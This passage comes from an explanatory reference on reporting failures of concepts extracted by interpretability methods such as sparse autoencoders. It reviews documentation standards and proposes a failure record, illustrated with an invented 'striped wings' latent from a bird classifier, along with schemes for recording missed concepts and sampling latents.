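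A detector with a false positive rate under 4% can still be wrong in one of every five cases where it reports a concept. A reader who has the counts of true and false positives and negatives can calculate the false positive, false negative, false discovery and false omission rates. However, a model card describes the whole model, and Mitchell and colleagues mention concept methods such as TCAV only as optional.

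*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) lists questions for people who create a dataset, including whether it is a sample of something larger and how representative it is, what errors it contains, who collected it, and whether they kept the raw data after cleaning it. The last question matters for the CUB bird dataset because anyone who has the original labels can undo the majority vote.

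*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) lists 36 items for describing an explanation method, including how accurately its explanations reflect the model, how well they generalise to similar cases, whether repeated runs give the same result, and how researchers validated the method. Sokol and Flach believe that such a list could have prevented some of the problems that other researchers found in LIME, a popular method whose explanations proved unstable. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. *Saliency Cards* (2022) similarly describes heatmap methods using ten attributes.

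Fact sheets and saliency cards describe a method rather than a particular result. A fact sheet could include a warning that CRAFT's components may change between runs, but it wouldn't normally list the ones that changed.

The closest thing to guidance for concept methods on images comes from medicine. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing TCAV at several layers, with examples from different hospitals and scanners, and with negative controls, which are concepts that should have no effect. For concept bottleneck models, it recommends comparing the predicted concepts with expert annotations and accounting for how much the experts disagree. This is good advice on what to test, but it doesn't include a format for recording a failure.

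No established standard seems to exist for reporting extracted concepts, let alone their failures. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, say that their field lacks a standardised way to audit experiments. They point to MIAME, a biology standard that sets out the minimum information others need to interpret and repeat a microarray experiment. Their example guidelines include reporting negative cases, checking a latent's recall and training with several seeds, but they leave the details for researchers to work out together.

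Public feature browsers record some of this information. On Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the latents of language models, the page for one latent of Google's Gemma 2 gives the layer, the size of the dictionary and the dataset the examples come from. It also lists three labels, each with the naming method and the model that wrote it. Two of the labels differ, which shows readers that the name is uncertain. One covers the word "explain" and its variations, while the other covers only "explain" or "explanation", so they differ on whether the latent should activate on "explained".

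Visitors to Neuronpedia can also vote on labels and add their own, and some labels have an automatic score. A low score or a competing label can suggest that a latent is doubtful, but neither identifies the type of failure. Comments could explain the failure, but the page for another Gemma latent gives its settings in detail and has no comments.

### A proposed record

The record below is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has tried it. It applies ideas from model cards, datasheets and fact sheets to a single failure.

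| Field | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model, layer, method, settings, seed and component number | Nobody can find the same component again |
| Probe dataset, and which images served for naming | Readers can't tell whether the label depends on the choice of images, or whether the test reused them |
| Reference standard and cut-off | "Missed" and "spurious" have no definite meaning |
| Type of failure | A developer may retrain an SAE that only needed a new label |
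| Images that show the failure, and how the researchers chose them | Readers can't check the judgement or tell typical cases from extreme ones |
| Both error rates, with counts | A component that responds to almost everything, or to almost nothing, can look good |
| Who judged, and how far they agreed | Disagreement between judges looks like an error in the component |
| Whether the failure recurs with other seeds | An accident of one training run looks like a fact about the model |
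| Suspected cause, and the evidence for it | Other papers may repeat a guess as a finding |
| What nobody tested | Readers may assume that the component passed |

Work on language models gives further reasons to fill in the technical fields. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in automatic label scores to pipeline choices, so a score means little without its settings. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines single explanations that describe many latents. Because a label can be shared in this way, the record needs the component's number too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that an SAE's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee that its features are reproducible. A good reconstruction score therefore can't replace the field for other seeds.

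Lan and colleagues illustrate the value of such details with an imaginary audit. Researchers claim to have found the components that a language model uses to recognise heart attacks from patients' descriptions. The auditors have the model version, code, seeds and data, so they can repeat the experiment with a different measure of success. By this measure, several components that had seemed important have a negligible or negative effect. The auditors could not have discovered this from the published figures alone.

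The type of failure can be more specific than "misnamed". *LLEXICORP* (2025), a system that explains image classifiers, has a language model compare each concept's label with the highlighted part of the picture. Its instructions distinguish three cases: a direct match, a shared visual feature (such as a husky's tail labelled "wolf tail"), and a concept that isn't in the picture. In the last case, the language model must also check whether the concept and the highlighted pattern often occur together. Recording that distinction would help, because testing for a co-occurring feature, such as a boat on water, requires different images from testing an unrelated label.

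Error rates need counts partly because papers use the same terms differently. Oikarinen and colleagues use "recall" to mean the component's precision, so a figure of "0.80 recall" is ambiguous. A count such as "120 of the 150 images on which the component responds" avoids the ambiguity.

### The record for the striped-wings component

The entry below uses the earlier bird example. All the added details are invented too.

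| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and method | Bird classifier, last layer before the output; top-k SAE with 4,096 latents and k = 32; seed 1; latent 2,817, labelled "striped wings" |
| Probe dataset | 1,000 bird photographs, none of them used for training or naming |
| Reference standard | The image; minimum F1 of 0.70 |
| Type of failure | Misnamed, since the latent responds to stripes of any kind; also narrowly fails to capture "striped wings" (F1 of 0.69) |
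| Images | File numbers for all 30 false alarms and all 80 misses; ten of each in print, drawn at random |
| Error rates | 30 of 150 responses wrong (20%, 95% interval 14% to 27%); 80 of 200 striped birds missed (40%, interval 33% to 47%) |
| Judges | Two people who could not see the activations, with a third to settle 50 disagreements; 95% agreement, kappa 0.85 |
| Other seeds | Three of four further SAEs have a latent for both striped wings and striped fences |
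| Suspected cause | False alarms: all 30 show a plain-winged bird in front of a striped fence. Misses: a linear probe finds stripes in 70 of the 80 birds, and in 52 of those the latent had a positive score below the top-k cutoff |
| Not tested | Effect on the predicted species; striped objects other than fences; other layers; photographs from other collections |

The false alarms and the misses need different repairs. Relabelling the latent as "stripes" fixes the false alarms on fences. The 52 birds below the cutoff are evidence that the limit on active latents causes many of the misses, and a developer could test this by retraining with another limit. The remaining 28 misses, including the ten in which the probe found no stripes, are still unexplained. If the researchers had written only "the latent sometimes misses striped wings, probably because of the cutoff", readers would not know that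 the explanation covers about two thirds of the cases.

### Recording a missed concept

Once the latent is labelled "stripes", no component on the list is labelled "striped wings". A record of a missed concept can't include a component number or top-activating images, so it has to describe the search instead. It should list every concept the researchers looked for, how they searched, and the best match they found, even if it was poor.

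Suppose that, before extracting anything, the researchers copy 60 attributes from a field guide. They train a linear probe for each one and then search all 4,096 latents, including those that pruning would discard, for the single latent or group of up to three with the highest F1 on new photographs. They run the same search on an untrained SAE as a control. Four of the 60 entries might read:

| Concept | F1 of the probe | Best match in the SAE | F1 of the match | Best F1 in the untrained SAE | Result |
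|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red belly | 0.91 | One latent | 0.84 | 0.22 | Found |
| Striped wings | 0.88 | One latent (2,817) | 0.69 | 0.36 | Missed |
| Curved bill | 0.80 | Three latents | 0.31 | 0.27 | Missed |
| Eye-ring | 0.12 | One latent | 0.11 | 0.11 | No sign that the model encodes it |

"Striped wings" and "curved bill" are both misses at a cut-off of 0.70, but the SAE has a useful latent for striped wings and hardly anything for curved bills. A reader who prefers a cut-off of 0.65 can count striped wings as found without repeating the search.

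The full list also lets researchers calculate a miss rate. If the probes detect 48 of the 60 attributes and the SAE has a good enough match for 41 of those, it misses 7 of 48, or 15%. The other 12 attributes don't count against the SAE, although a nonlinear probe might show that the model encodes some of them. The 15% applies only to this field guide's attributes. Fixing the list in advance prevents researchers from adding concepts after seeing the results, which can make the method look better or worse.

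### How many components to document

Nobody can fill in the whole record for every latent. In the earlier protocol, people checked 400 images for one component. With two judges each spending two seconds per image, that takes about 27 minutes of work, so the 3,103 latents that ConceptScope kept would take about 1,380 hours. Neuronpedia's search covers 50 million latents and other directions, which is too many for people to check fully.

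Checking a random sample of 100 latents, plus 12 that a paper's conclusions depend on, would take about 50 hours. If 12 of the 100 random latents have the wrong label, the error rate for the whole dictionary is probably between 7% and 20%, or roughly 220 to 610 of ConceptScope's latents. Retraining with other seeds takes a lot of compute, but each new SAE can be used to check all the latents.

The random sample gives the failure rate but doesn't identify the bad latents outside it. It can also miss rare faults. If 1% of latents have a certain fault, a sample of 100 will contain none of them 37% of the time. So if a paper claims that a classifier relies on bird feeders to recognise hummingbirds, the "bird feeder" latent needs its own record even if it wasn't in the sample. Researchers should report such latents separately from the random ones, because they often choose a latent for its surprising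 label, and a surprising label may be more likely to be wrong.

For all the other latents, a program can fill in the settings, the latent's number and an automatic score with almost no effort. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because they want the creators of a dataset to think about their answers. This objection applies only weakly to a seed or a layer number, and much more strongly to the suspected cause and to what nobody tested. Researchers will also be most tempted to leave those last two fields blank.

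Sokol and Flach admit that a complete fact sheet takes a lot of work, and suggest that people other than a method's inventors could add to it over time. Others could add to a record of failures in the same way if the original researchers publish the component and the images. However, a form can't guarantee honest reporting. Mitchell and colleagues say that a model card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. One easy safeguard is to publish the random seed used to draw the sample of latents, so that others can check whether any inconvenient ones were left out.
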